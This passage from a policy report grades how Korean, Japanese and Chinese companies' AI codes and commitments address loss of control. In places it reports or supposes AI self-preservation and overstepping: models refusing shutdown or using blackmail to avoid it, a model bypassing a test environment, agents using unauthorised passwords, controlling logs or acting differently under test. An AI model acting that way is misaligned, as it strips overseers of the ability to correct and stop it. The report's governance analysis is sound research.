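A review process called CHEC 2.0 connects the layers and follows each service from planning until after its launch. This structure would work for loss of control if the company added it to the list of risks. But the board makes the final decision only on the matters "that ASF 2.0 seeks to manage and oversee", so a risk missing from the framework has no obvious way to reach the board.

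The text comes closest to addressing loss of control in its last pages, on AI agents. Naver describes them as services that "autonomously reason and act within the scope delegated by users", and commits to looking for risks that need a new definition as these services change. Naver's wording assumes that an agent will stay within its scope, which is not the case in a loss of control. Version 2.0 is therefore at Level 1, based on its general provisions for oversight.

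### Why Naver changed it

Naver gives three reasons for the new framework. First, it is building AI into its existing services, a strategy it calls On-Service AI, and the same model can pose different risks in different services. Second, it used to rely on a single large model for everything but now combines several, including some from other companies. Third, the AI Basic Act is now in force.

These are good reasons to check services in addition to models, but not instead of them. If Naver combines its own model with other people's, it needs to understand the behaviour of more models.

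Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, presented the framework at a forum in Seoul on 8 July. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Song said the challenge had grown from making one model safe to safely running services that combine many models and have tens of millions of users. Lee reports nothing from Song about loss of control. Neither the framework nor Naver's safety page explains why it was left out.

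One plausible explanation is commercial. *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee 2026) reports that Naver has chosen to make use of its own services rather than compete with the global technology companies on general-purpose language models. A company that has stopped competing on those models might well drop a procedure written for frontier models. Another small change in the text fits this explanation. In 2024 Naver said it would work with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, but version 2.0 no longer names the forum as a partner.

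This does not support the capability view, because Naver has never argued that its models are too weak to pose the risk, and it still builds very large ones. Han (2026), in *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive*, describes a joint project with LG to develop two security models in the 700-billion-parameter class, using 4,000 graphics processors and 830 terabytes of training data. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number roughly measures its size.) Skill at attacking computers does not by itself mean that an AI is out of control. But gaining unauthorized access is one of the four signs of loss of control, so a company that helps train models with that skill would have a use for the procedure that Naver dropped.

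It's also unclear whether the 2024 text still applies. The version number suggests that it doesn't, and Naver's safety page offers only the ethics principles and version 2.0 for download. Yet the 2024 file lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, and the center did not exist until March 2026. Somebody at Naver must have updated the file more than 20 months after its release without removing the quarterly assessment or marking the text as withdrawn, though the update may have been purely administrative. Version 2.0 has probably replaced the earlier commitments, but Naver has not announced that it has ended them.

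Naver has since published a progress report on how it applies the framework. 정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*, describes version 2.0 as covering the performance and risk level of AI models as well as the protection of users and services. The framework's own text contains rather less about models. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reports that Naver has divided the risks into 110 items and checked 10,000 cases. The 110 items could easily include an agent that exceeds its permissions or ignores an order to stop, but the number alone doesn't show whether they do. If they do, Naver's working documents are at Level 2 or higher even though the framework is not.

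### LG's "future risks"

LG AI Research, which develops the LG group's EXAONE models, has a list twice as long. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025*, published on 19 February 2026, contains the group's ethics principles and, in an appendix, a risk taxonomy called K-AUT (Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy). Developers use such a taxonomy, a catalogue of the ways a model might do harm, to decide what to test. K-AUT, which LG AI Research presented at an international AI summit in India, has 226 detailed categories in four domains: universal human values, social safety, Korean contextual specificity, and "Emerging and future risks".

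If LG's taxonomy lists loss of control, it is probably in the fourth domain. The other three have different origins. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* names the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, and Korean law, society and culture among the taxonomy's sources. The Universal Declaration dates from 1948 and does not cover machines that resist being switched off.

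But a domain's name is weak evidence of what it covers. "Future risks" could include AI that copies itself or deceives its testers. It could also be limited to problems such as convincing fake videos or mass unemployment, with nothing about loss of control.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists LG's K-EXAONE under four headings that closely match the K-AUT domains, including "Future Risk". According to Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, K-EXAONE scored 95 on Future Risk in January 2026, ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 90.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 62.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with 54.7 and LG's own EXAONE 4.0 with 46.7. Future Risk was the weakest heading for the three lowest-scoring models, so models don't automatically do well on it, and LG evidently improved on whatever the category measures.

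What a safety benchmark measures matters more than the score. Benchmarks usually grade a model's answers to prompts, but a model could give an impeccable answer about why AI should accept being shut down and still, when acting as an agent, disable the process that was about to stop it. LG AI Research has since released K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, an average safety score of 94.6. An average is even less informative about control, because a model could do badly on a handful of questions about it without noticeably changing the average.

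K-AUT's level therefore depends on the wording of its categories. It would be at Level 2 if a category plainly described loss of control, and at Level 3 if that category were also properly tested. Without such a category, it would be at Level 0 or 1. LG has a category of future risks, but that does not mean LG tests for loss of control.

In the opening message of the Korean edition, *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서*, LG AI Research warns that if a few players hold the technology, the diversity and autonomy of the whole field could suffer. It wants its own world-class models partly so that its views on AI safety will carry weight abroad, and it presents the taxonomy as the safeguard that goes with them. Kim Myung-joo of Korea's AI Safety Institute makes a similar case for catching up. The rivalry view predicts that a company with such worries will keep the leaders' risks off its own list, but LG made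 a longer list that includes a place for future risks.

### KT, Kakao, Samsung and SK Telecom

The telecommunications company KT has a taxonomy that is easier to assess. It underlies *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark KT developed with Korea University for models that handle both images and text. According to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*, the researchers tested 12 models, including Google's Gemma and Naver's HyperCLOVA X, on 14,135 samples. As the headline indicates, much of the interest is in Korean topics such as rental fraud and the territorial dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands.

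Unlike Naver, the KT researchers classify each risk by how the harm comes about. In principle, this suits loss of control, which is a cause of harm more than a type of victim. To cover "contemporary and emerging threats", they also include two risks they call AI-native, weaponization and anthropomorphism. Weaponization is misuse rather than loss of control. Anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as a person, could lead people to trust an AI too much, but that is very different from being unable to stop it. The taxonomy is at Level 0 on its AI-native risks. This is weak evidence of KT's views as a company, because a benchmark of image-and-text prompts is an unlikely place to cover agents that escape.

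Kakao, which runs Korea's dominant messaging app, has published safety scores for some very small models. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, two versions of Kanana-2, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, each scored 0.70 overall, slightly better than comparable Gemma models and clearly better than Qwen. The capability view is most convincing for models like these, because nobody seriously expects a model of that size to escape human control, and a shutdown clause written for it would serve no purpose.

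Kakao wants to extend its evaluations to agents, where an AI's access matters as well as its capability. Kim Kyung-hoon, Kakao's AI safety lead, told a developer conference on 13 October 2026 that the company was building a system to detect, assess and respond to AI risks as agents spread. *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도* (박, 2026) reports that Kakao intends to add technical measures to its services soon to detect such risks. *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로* (유, 2026) reports that Kakao and Naver are also combining their own assessments with outside verification.

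How much this relates to loss of control depends on what Kakao counts as an agent risk. Software that flags an agent for using a password nobody gave it would test for one of the four signs, whatever Kakao calls it, unlike software that only catches mistakes such as booking the wrong restaurant.

The evidence on Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom is mainly a corporate pledge made in Seoul in May 2024, which is a separate text from the Seoul commitments on frontier AI. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety* reports that in November 2024 these two companies, Naver, Kakao, KT and LG AI Research described how they had carried out the pledge. They spoke about risk management plans, technical research and internal governance. All of these concern how a company organises its safety work, and a risk management plan may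 or may not cover loss of control.

### The documents side by side

The table gives no level for a company when the only evidence is a pledge or a plan, because grading a code requires its wording. A missing level does not mean that the company's code omits loss of control.

| Document | Date | Risk categories present | Risk categories absent | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, AI ethics principles | 2021 | Discrimination, poor explanation, physical harm, privacy and data security | Loss of control, misuse | 1, read generously |
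| Naver, AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | Loss of control, misuse | Privacy | 3, narrowly |
| Naver, blog post on AI safety | 19 August 2024 | Technological limitations, misuse, loss of control (mainly the passive kind) | AI that actively resists control | 2 |
| Naver, ASF 2.0 | 7 July 2026 | Harm to life, economic value and equal treatment, each for three groups | Loss of control, biochemical weapons | 1 |
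| LG AI Research, K-AUT | February 2026 | Human values, social safety, Korean context, emerging and future risks | Not established for loss of control | Open |
| KT and Korea University, KSAFE-MM taxonomy | May 2026 | Weaponization and anthropomorphism, as AI-native risks | Loss of control, among the AI-native risks | 0 |
| Kakao, plans for agent safety | August to October 2026 | Agent risks, not further defined | Not established | None given |
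| Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom, Seoul corporate pledge | May 2024 | Risk management in general | Not established | None given |

The two texts that certainly name loss of control both date from the summer of 2024, within three months of the AI Seoul Summit. Lee describes the first framework as unveiled at the summit, although it is dated about four weeks later. In the blog post, Naver says that its three types of risk are the ones participants identified at the first such summit, in Britain in 2023. Naver probably took the loss-of-control category from those discussions, not from anything its own models had done. That would help explain why the category had a definition and a timetable but no description of what to look for, and why Naver could drop it two years later without giving a reason.

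## What Japanese companies' codes say

Large Japanese companies write about AI mainly as a human rights issue. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NTT and SoftBank name risks such as discrimination, privacy breaches and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. They promise in general terms that people will supervise their AI. The headings of Sony's and NEC's principles follow much the same pattern. None of these documents has an equivalent of Naver's 2024 definition of loss of control, but Fujitsu has a rule for stopping projects, and Naver no longer does.

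### Harm from the way people use AI

When NEC enacted its principles in April 2019, it explained that AI enriches people's lives but may lead to invasions of privacy or discrimination "depending on how it is utilized" (NEC, 2019). The seven principles are fairness, privacy, transparency, the responsibility to explain, proper utilisation, the development of AI and talent, and dialogue with stakeholders (NEC, 2022).

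Other companies also see the danger in how AI is used. Fujitsu writes in *AI Ethics* that "the way AI is used" can have unforeseen and harmful consequences, and mentions concern about human rights violations. The telecommunications group NTT opens its AI charter with fears that using AI could lead to "unintended discrimination and unjustified restrictions".

This framing suits cases in which one party uses AI on another, such as a bank using a biased model to reject loan applicants. The remedy there is to make the bank behave better. The framing does not suit loss of control, where the harm comes from what a system does once people can no longer direct it. A company could follow all seven of NEC's headings without checking whether an AI agent will reliably stop when told to.

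The codes' age partly explains this. Sony wrote its guidelines in 2018, and Fujitsu and NEC wrote theirs in early 2019, years before chatbots became popular. But age can't be the whole explanation, because these companies have kept adding to their rules. Fujitsu, for example, updated a white paper on its AI ethics practices in March 2026 to take account of more advanced AI.

Sony was the first Japanese company to join the Partnership on AI, an international body that promotes responsible AI, and it set up an ethics committee in 2019. Sony (2022) lists seven items in its guidelines, including privacy, fairness and transparency, and the electronics industry association JEITA gives the same list. No heading mentions security or human oversight, though "Provision of Trusted Products and Services" could include a clause on either, so the headings alone aren't enough to place Sony on the reading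 scale.

Hitachi and SoftBank go further and grade risks by seriousness. Hitachi's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists seven items that the company addresses in every project, including safety, privacy, fairness and security. Hitachi treats a risk as high if it affects human life or fundamental rights, or influences "people's emotions and thoughts". The last criterion is unusual and would cover a manipulative chatbot.

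SoftBank sorts its AI services into four risk levels, from low to prohibited. SoftBank's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the level depends on the categories of the EU's AI Act, on whether the service is for a sensitive sector such as finance or telecommunications, and on the company's own criteria, including numbers of users and revenue. These are reasonable measures of how many customers a fault could hurt, but not of how much damage an AI agent could do if it stopped following instructions. An agent that a dozen engineers use to maintain a network has few users and brings in no revenue, but it may have credentials for every system. SoftBank might still rate it as high-risk, but because telecommunications is a sensitive sector rather than because of the agent's access.

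### "Human-centred" and "human autonomy"

Fujitsu promises to "strive for Human Centric AI", and SoftBank's ethics policy also includes human-centred principles. These phrases sound more relevant to loss of control than they are, because they concern whose interests AI should serve. An AI that refused to shut down would violate such a principle, but so would a ticket machine that elderly people can't use, so the principle is too broad to show a tester what to look for.

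"Human Autonomy" is one of the six principles in NTT's charter, which its IT services subsidiary NTT DATA has also adopted. In AI ethics, human autonomy usually means that people should be free to make their own choices, without a machine manipulating them or deciding for them. Fujitsu's commitment to AI that "respects and supports people's decision making" is similar. Both are somewhat relevant to the passive kind of loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions. Research on loss of control is more often concerned with the AI's autonomy, meaning how much it can do without people.

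Of the six companies, NTT comes closest to naming active loss of control, because it treats automation itself as a source of danger. NTT (2024) writes in its charter's principle on security that "Automated AI systems will bring more benefits but even more risks." It promises to keep these systems safe by "understanding the details of their operations" and preparing for anticipated risks.

But the promise is hard to keep, because developers of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) do not fully understand how their models produce an answer. In the preface, NTT itself predicts that AI will soon solve everyday problems "without human awareness or understanding". The sentence also does not specify the greater risks, which could include an AI that resists control or just a billing system that repeats the same mistake many times. On a generous reading, the charter is at Level 1.

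Codes written about the use of AI are now being applied to AI that manages other AI. In August 2026 NEC set up a corporate unit in which AI agents carry out and manage work across four tiers, according to MLex's *Japan's NEC launches autonomous AI corporate unit* (2026). People make the final decisions, NEC monitors the agents' activities and risks in real time, and matters that need human judgement go to human managers. NEC also plans to sell what it develops in the unit.

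The referral is the weak point, because if the agents decide which matters need a person, human oversight depends on their cooperation. Real-time monitoring would help, provided the agents can't alter what the monitors see. NEC's *AI and Human Rights* describes AI governance under the company's Chief Digital Officer and a risk committee that the board oversees. These people could take responsibility for this question, but the principles they apply are the seven from 2019.

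### Fujitsu's ethics check

Of the six companies, Fujitsu publishes the clearest rule for refusing a project. It also describes what happens before and after that decision. As Fujitsu explains the process, it works roughly like this:

1. Every AI business has to go through an AI Ethics Check. Each region runs its own, under a regional AI Ethics Leader.
2. Staff from departments such as technology, business development, human rights and legal affairs review the proposal together.
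3. If the business cannot reduce the risks they identify, Fujitsu rejects it and it goes no further.
4. Development and delivery projects also undergo a risk assessment. Contracts define what the customer may use the AI for, and Fujitsu sets up procedures for incidents and for keeping a "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who can check or approve what the AI does.
5. Fujitsu stops developing or using any system that the EU's AI Act would prohibit.
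6. Once the AI is running, Fujitsu monitors its behaviour. When a model is updated, staff repeat earlier tests and analyse the risks again, taking account of changes in the operating environment.

Employees, customers and other users can report problems through a hotline. An outside AI ethics committee meets twice a year with the chief executive present, and the board receives a summary.

A review like this should be good at catching harms that are visible in the plan. Suppose a customer wants a tool to rank job applicants, and the training data come from a firm that mostly hired men. The reviewers can see the purpose and the source of the data before anyone builds the tool, and Fujitsu has software for measuring unfairness. If the bias can't be reduced, the project ends. The review would also catch plans to build a system that European law bans or to reuse medical records without permission.

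The proposal review is much less likely to catch an agent that behaves in ways nobody planned. For example, a proposal for an agent that maintains a customer's servers would probably pass, because the purpose is legitimate, the agent handles little personal data, and a technician approves each change. Months later, the agent might find a stored password that lets it make changes without the technician's approval. Nothing in the proposal would have revealed this. The reviewers would have had to ask what the agent could do with its access if it ignored its instructions, and somebody would have had to test it.

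Fujitsu's later steps might still catch the problem. Monitoring could show changes that no technician approved, unless the agent also controls the logs. The new risk analysis is a good time to check what an agent can access, but Fujitsu ties it to model updates, so it might not happen when a customer only gives the agent another tool. Repeating old tests helps least, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

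Fujitsu's closest reference to loss of control is a promise to respond to issues so as to "help prevent unintended behavior, misuse, and overreliance". Unintended behaviour would include an agent that escapes, but also a chatbot that answers in the wrong language. Together with the human in the loop, this promise puts Fujitsu at Level 1.

Fujitsu can stop any AI business whose risks it cannot reduce, but it does not list loss of control among those risks. Naver's 2024 framework named loss of control, but its rule for keeping a product off the market applied only to misuse. Fujitsu's gap looks easier to close, since the company would mostly need to add questions to an existing review and find people who can test the answers. Even then, a model that its researchers are still training might never come before the reviewers, because Fujitsu applies the check to AI "businesses", which presumably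 means work for customers.

### The Hiroshima Process and its questionnaire

Japanese companies also report on their AI risk management to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. This reporting grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process's main product for companies is the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

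Unlike the companies' own codes, the G7 code clearly names one of the four signs of loss of control. It lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" among the risks that developers should attend to in testing. This puts the code at Level 2 rather than Level 3, because developers need only "devote attention" to the risk "as appropriate" and the code includes no particular test or response.

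The OECD didn't ask companies that report on how they follow this code to discuss self-replication. In the first version of its questionnaire, from February 2025, it asked how a company defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and how it tests its models. A company could answer every question in full without considering whether a model might copy itself.

Japan took part more readily than any other country. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) names seven companies that had said they would report: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. All seven did so between 11 and 23 April 2025, according to the OECD's list of reports. Hitachi and the AI company ABEJA followed in November. Sony is not on the list. According to a later ministry guide, nine of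 the 25 organisations that had reported by May 2026 were Japanese and seven were American.

This willingness is weak evidence against the rivalry view, at least for Japan. These companies joined a reporting scheme that also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and is based on a code that mentions self-replication. If they avoid the subject, suspicion of the leading American companies is probably not the main reason.

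### What the companies answered in 2025

Neither NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) nor Preferred Networks' report mentions self-replication or loss of control. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and SoftBank also don't mention them in their answers on risk, security and transparency, where one would expect them.

The companies describe a good deal of testing, mostly for vulnerability to attack and for bad answers. Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a scanner that checks language models for more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities, alongside software that blocks attacks. SoftBank puts fixed hostile questions to its models and checks the replies for harmful content, bias and breaches of privacy. NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes mostly ordinary computer security tests, such as simulated break-ins.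 NTT tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and seeks outside red-teaming for language models that the general public uses.

All of this is useful, but none of it tests for loss of control, any more than Naver's red-teaming did.

The companies give similar answers about test environments. They keep tests separate from their commercial systems, and NEC also blocks outside networks. They seem to be guarding against accidents and intruders, although blocking outside networks would also make it harder for an agent to escape.

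On human control, NTT plans to monitor the inputs and outputs of some of its systems, "ensuring ongoing oversight and responsive action". SoftBank requires executives to review high-risk services and does not release services that fall short of its quality standards. This rule, like Fujitsu's, could stop a dangerous system if the standards covered the danger.

Hitachi's answers somewhat support the capability view. The company has no large language model of its own, so it can't be expected to test one for self-replication during training. The EMA Lab, University of Tokyo (2025), which interviewed reporting companies, warns against using the reports to rank companies without considering their different business models. The same caution applies to a table of levels, because a Level 1 for Hitachi does not mean the same as a Level 1 for a model developer.

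Hitachi runs AI in places where control matters, such as industrial plants. It helped shape an international technical report on functional safety, which covers functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. A good safety function works even when the main controller fails, which is close to what loss of control calls for. However, this approach is easier to apply to a controller that can act only through a few valves than to an agent with an internet connection. Hitachi also names AI agents as a source of "emerging risks" but does not describe those risks. It promises to revise its rules as necessary.

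### The new questions

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which comes much closer to addressing loss of control. Companies can tick a box to report that they have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the form lists "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities" as an example. Other boxes cover the risks of AI agents and of several agents interacting. The testing options now include limiting a system's outbound internet access, and switching off or simulating its most powerful capabilities.

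A tick in the first box will be hard to interpret because the box covers thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A company with a threshold only for biological weapons could tick it honestly. The written answers will matter more, because the OECD asks how the company decides that a severe risk is unreasonable and invites it to describe any special procedures for agents. But a company without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead.

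On 2 October 2026, the OECD published second reports from Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten, and a first report from Ubie. As of 19 November, its list had no second report from SoftBank or Preferred Networks. The levels in the table below are for the 2025 reports, and answers to the new questions could raise them. The OECD does not check reports in either version before publishing them, so readers have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

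### Preferred Networks and Sakana AI

The capability view is a weaker defence for companies that train models themselves. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, develops the PLaMo series of language models, yet its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is among the least detailed. The report does not make clear whether the company red-teamed its models at all. The company wrote in one answer that it was "considering" red-teaming for its language models, and in another that it red-teams products "as necessary". It also planned to use test sets for bias and security.

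Preferred Networks takes its risk categories from outside sources, mainly the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business and an industry guideline on AI quality. Its *AI Governance* describes a framework "aligned with government guidelines". NTT and SoftBank draw on the same government guidelines and on the EU's AI Act.

This is some of the best evidence for the state view in Japan. Companies there seem to let governments decide which risks belong on the list. If so, a change in official guidance might reach several companies' checklists within a year or two, without anyone having to persuade each board. The companies would probably also omit any risk that the guidelines omit.

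Sakana AI, another Tokyo developer, has published work on self-improving AI systems. The G7's warning about models that train other models applies more directly to this research than to most of what the reporting companies describe. The new OECD question about autonomy thresholds would also apply, but Sakana AI is not listed among the companies that have reported. Because reporting is voluntary, this doesn't show whether the company has a safety framework for the research, and the table leaves its level open.

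### Levels of the Japanese documents

For Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and SoftBank, the OECD report's level is based on the answers about risk, security and transparency. "Read generously" means the text describes people monitoring or reviewing AI but does not clearly promise that they can overrule it.

| Document | Date | Risk categories present | Nearest wording to loss of control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
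| Sony, AI Ethics Guidelines | 2018 | Privacy, fairness, transparency | None in the headings | Open |
| NEC, AI and Human Rights Principles | April 2019 | Privacy, discrimination, transparency, improper use | None in the headings | Open |
| NEC, OECD report | April 2025 | Security, bias, data leaks | Monitoring of system logs | 1, read generously |
| Fujitsu, AI commitment and governance rules | 2019, with later additions | Unfairness, data protection, misuse, overreliance | "Unintended behavior"; human-in-the-loop | 1 |
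| Fujitsu, OECD report | April 2025 | Ethical bias, security vulnerabilities, privacy | Risk monitoring while a model is in use | 1, read generously |
| Hitachi, OECD report, including its principles | November 2025 | Safety, privacy, discrimination, security | AI agents as a source of "emerging risks" | 1, read generously |
| NTT, AI charter | 2024 | Human autonomy, fairness, security, privacy | Automated systems bring "even more risks" | 1, read generously |
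| NTT, OECD report | April 2025 | Hallucination, bias, privacy, misuse | "Ongoing oversight" of inputs and outputs | 1 |
| SoftBank, OECD report, including its ethics policy | April 2025 | Harmful content, bias, privacy, security | Executive review of high-risk services | 1, read generously |
| Preferred Networks, OECD report | April 2025 | Bias, security, privacy | Monitoring of incidents after release | 1, read generously |
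| Sakana AI | None given | Not established | Not established | Open |

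## What Chinese companies' codes and commitments say

Large Chinese AI developers have made many of their public safety promises jointly. In December 2024, 17 companies signed six commitments, one of which mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. A restatement seven months later dropped the phrase. A Chinese framework also sets limits for AI that deceives people or copies itself, but a state-backed laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it, not the companies that sell the models.

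### The companies' own rules

Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance are large technology groups that train AI models alongside their other businesses. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are younger firms whose main business is their models. There is little evidence on the companies' individual codes. The most useful is second-hand and comes from *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu helped with the report.

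CAICT writes that Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and has compliance requirements for personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. "Model safety" could in principle cover a model that resists shutdown, but the label alone doesn't show whether it does. Tencent has an internal body for AI safety governance, and one of its laboratories built a tool that scans the software underneath AI systems for vulnerabilities. The tool would help keep intruders out but would do less about a model that misuses access it already has.

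CAICT's examples are more revealing than these descriptions. It advises developers to set two kinds of limits, citing Alibaba's compliance list as its example for "red lines and bottom lines" and OpenAI as its example for "frontier risks". According to CAICT, OpenAI checks its models for dangerous autonomy, among other things, and deploys only those it rates as medium risk or lower. CAICT's examples of tests for deceptive models are also foreign, including ones from Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI.

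CAICT had been collecting Chinese companies' safety practices since March 2025. If one of those companies had published a limit on autonomy or a test for deception, CAICT would have had good reason to cite it. The lack of such a citation is the best available hint about what the codes omit, though it doesn't prove that no such document exists.

It also shows that "red line" (红线, *hóngxiàn*) needs careful reading in Chinese industry documents, because CAICT uses the term for legal compliance. A company that promises to respect red lines may therefore mean illegal content rather than dangerous model abilities. This fits an observation that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* attributes to another CAICT report: foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

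Ignorance doesn't explain the gap, because CAICT describes two experiments in which models resisted being shut down. In one, OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often used blackmail to avoid being switched off. CAICT lists both under "uncontrollable behaviour" (行为不可控). But its outlook treats AI that surpasses people and may not share their interests as a matter for the distant future. Its priorities for the short and medium term are tracing AI-generated content, making models explainable, improving company management and developing tests for each industry. This is close to the capability view, although CAICT's own examples of models resisting shutdown are from 2025.

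### The six commitments of December 2024

The joint text is easier to assess because its full wording is public. CAICT drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* for the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by the same ministry. The alliance launched them on 24 December 2024.

Eight of the nine companies signed, though some appear under unfamiliar names in the English list. DeepSeek is listed as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", while ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment, did not sign. It was also not among the five companies that had joined by July 2025 (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE), and CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026.

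The signatories promise the following:

1. **Safety teams.** Each company names a person responsible for AI safety, sets up specialist teams, defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and manages risk from development through deployment. It also takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models.
2. **Red-teaming.** Experts test models before each release or update. For large models they concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
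3. **Data.** Companies guard against data poisoning, in which someone plants bad training data to change a model's behaviour. They encrypt operational data and restrict access to it.
4. **Infrastructure.** Companies monitor the hardware and software on which their AI runs, simulate attacks on it, and prepare an emergency response with clear responsibilities.
5. **Transparency.** Companies disclose their safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks.
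6. **Research.** Companies assess risks in new applications, "including potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", and publish what they find. The examples are agents and "embodied intelligence", which means AI in robots and other physical machines.

The first commitment partly answers the responsibility view, because it requires a named person and a team. It is less certain how much that person could do about a problem. CAICT observes that in large companies, one business department is usually responsible for AI safety and struggles to coordinate the rest of the group.

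The "baselines" leave much more to the company than capability thresholds do. The Chinese phrase, 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, literally means "safety risk baselines that meet actual needs". Each company decides what it needs, and the text does not require any specific action when a model falls short. A company could satisfy the clause by deciding that 99% of a chatbot's answers must be free of illegal content.

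The infrastructure commitment has the only emergency procedure in the text. It could be useful if an agent broke into a server, since monitoring might catch the break-in regardless of who or what was behind it. But the commitment is evidently meant for ordinary attackers, not for an agent with a valid password.

Only the sixth commitment comes close to addressing loss of control, and its phrase "uncontrollable elements" is vague. Chinese usage doesn't settle its meaning. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. According to the glossary, 失控 ("loss of control") in general use can mean either that something fails to operate by its rules or as people wish, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A warehouse robot that drops boxes fits the first meaning,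 but only the second resembles loss of control as this report uses the term.

There is still a fair case for placing the commitments at Level 2, though it depends on a generous reading of the clause. The clause is about agents, where the concern is most relevant, and CAICT, which drafted it, later classified refusals to shut down under almost the same term. Even on that reading, the signatories promise only to study the problem. They do not have to pass a test or delay a release because of what they find.

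### What the Seoul text has and the Chinese text lacks

Seven months before the Chinese commitments, 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compares the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) and believes, based on their shared language, that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. In both, signatories promise to red-team their models, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to organise themselves for safety.

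The main difference is that the Seoul commitments set limits that determine what companies do after a bad test result, and the Chinese text has no equivalent. Under the Seoul commitments, companies identify the risks they would find unacceptable and plan what to do if a model reaches them. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, signatories also agreed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy models whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate.

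Suppose red-teamers find that a new model deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. A company that signed the Seoul commitments and set a limit for deception must reduce the risk or hold the model back. A company that signed only the Chinese commitments has already done its red-teaming, and could describe the problem in the model's documentation and release the model immediately.

The Seoul text lets companies choose their own limits, which weakens it on loss of control because they can leave that risk out, as Naver's second framework does.

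The Chinese commitments are stronger on the security of data and infrastructure, and Singer notes that they include a line on open-source models. This line is relevant to loss of control because a company cannot recall published weights. However, companies can decide for themselves which measures are "appropriate", so they could comply by using a licence that forbids illegal use.

Singer suggests a possible economic reason for the difference. China wants AI to boost growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, the government wants to signal that it is embracing AI and will not overregulate it. Red lines could look too restrictive. This explanation is plausible, since a rule that might stop a release costs a company more than other kinds of promise.

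The drafters knew about the alternative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT asked signatories to send details of their safety work by 15 March 2025, referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. This counts against the rivalry view, because an institution that saw frontier safety frameworks mainly as a way to hold China back would be unlikely to recommend them to Chinese companies as examples. However, when CAICT summarised the Seoul commitments in 2026, it described them as a promise to complete specified tests before release and left out the limits.

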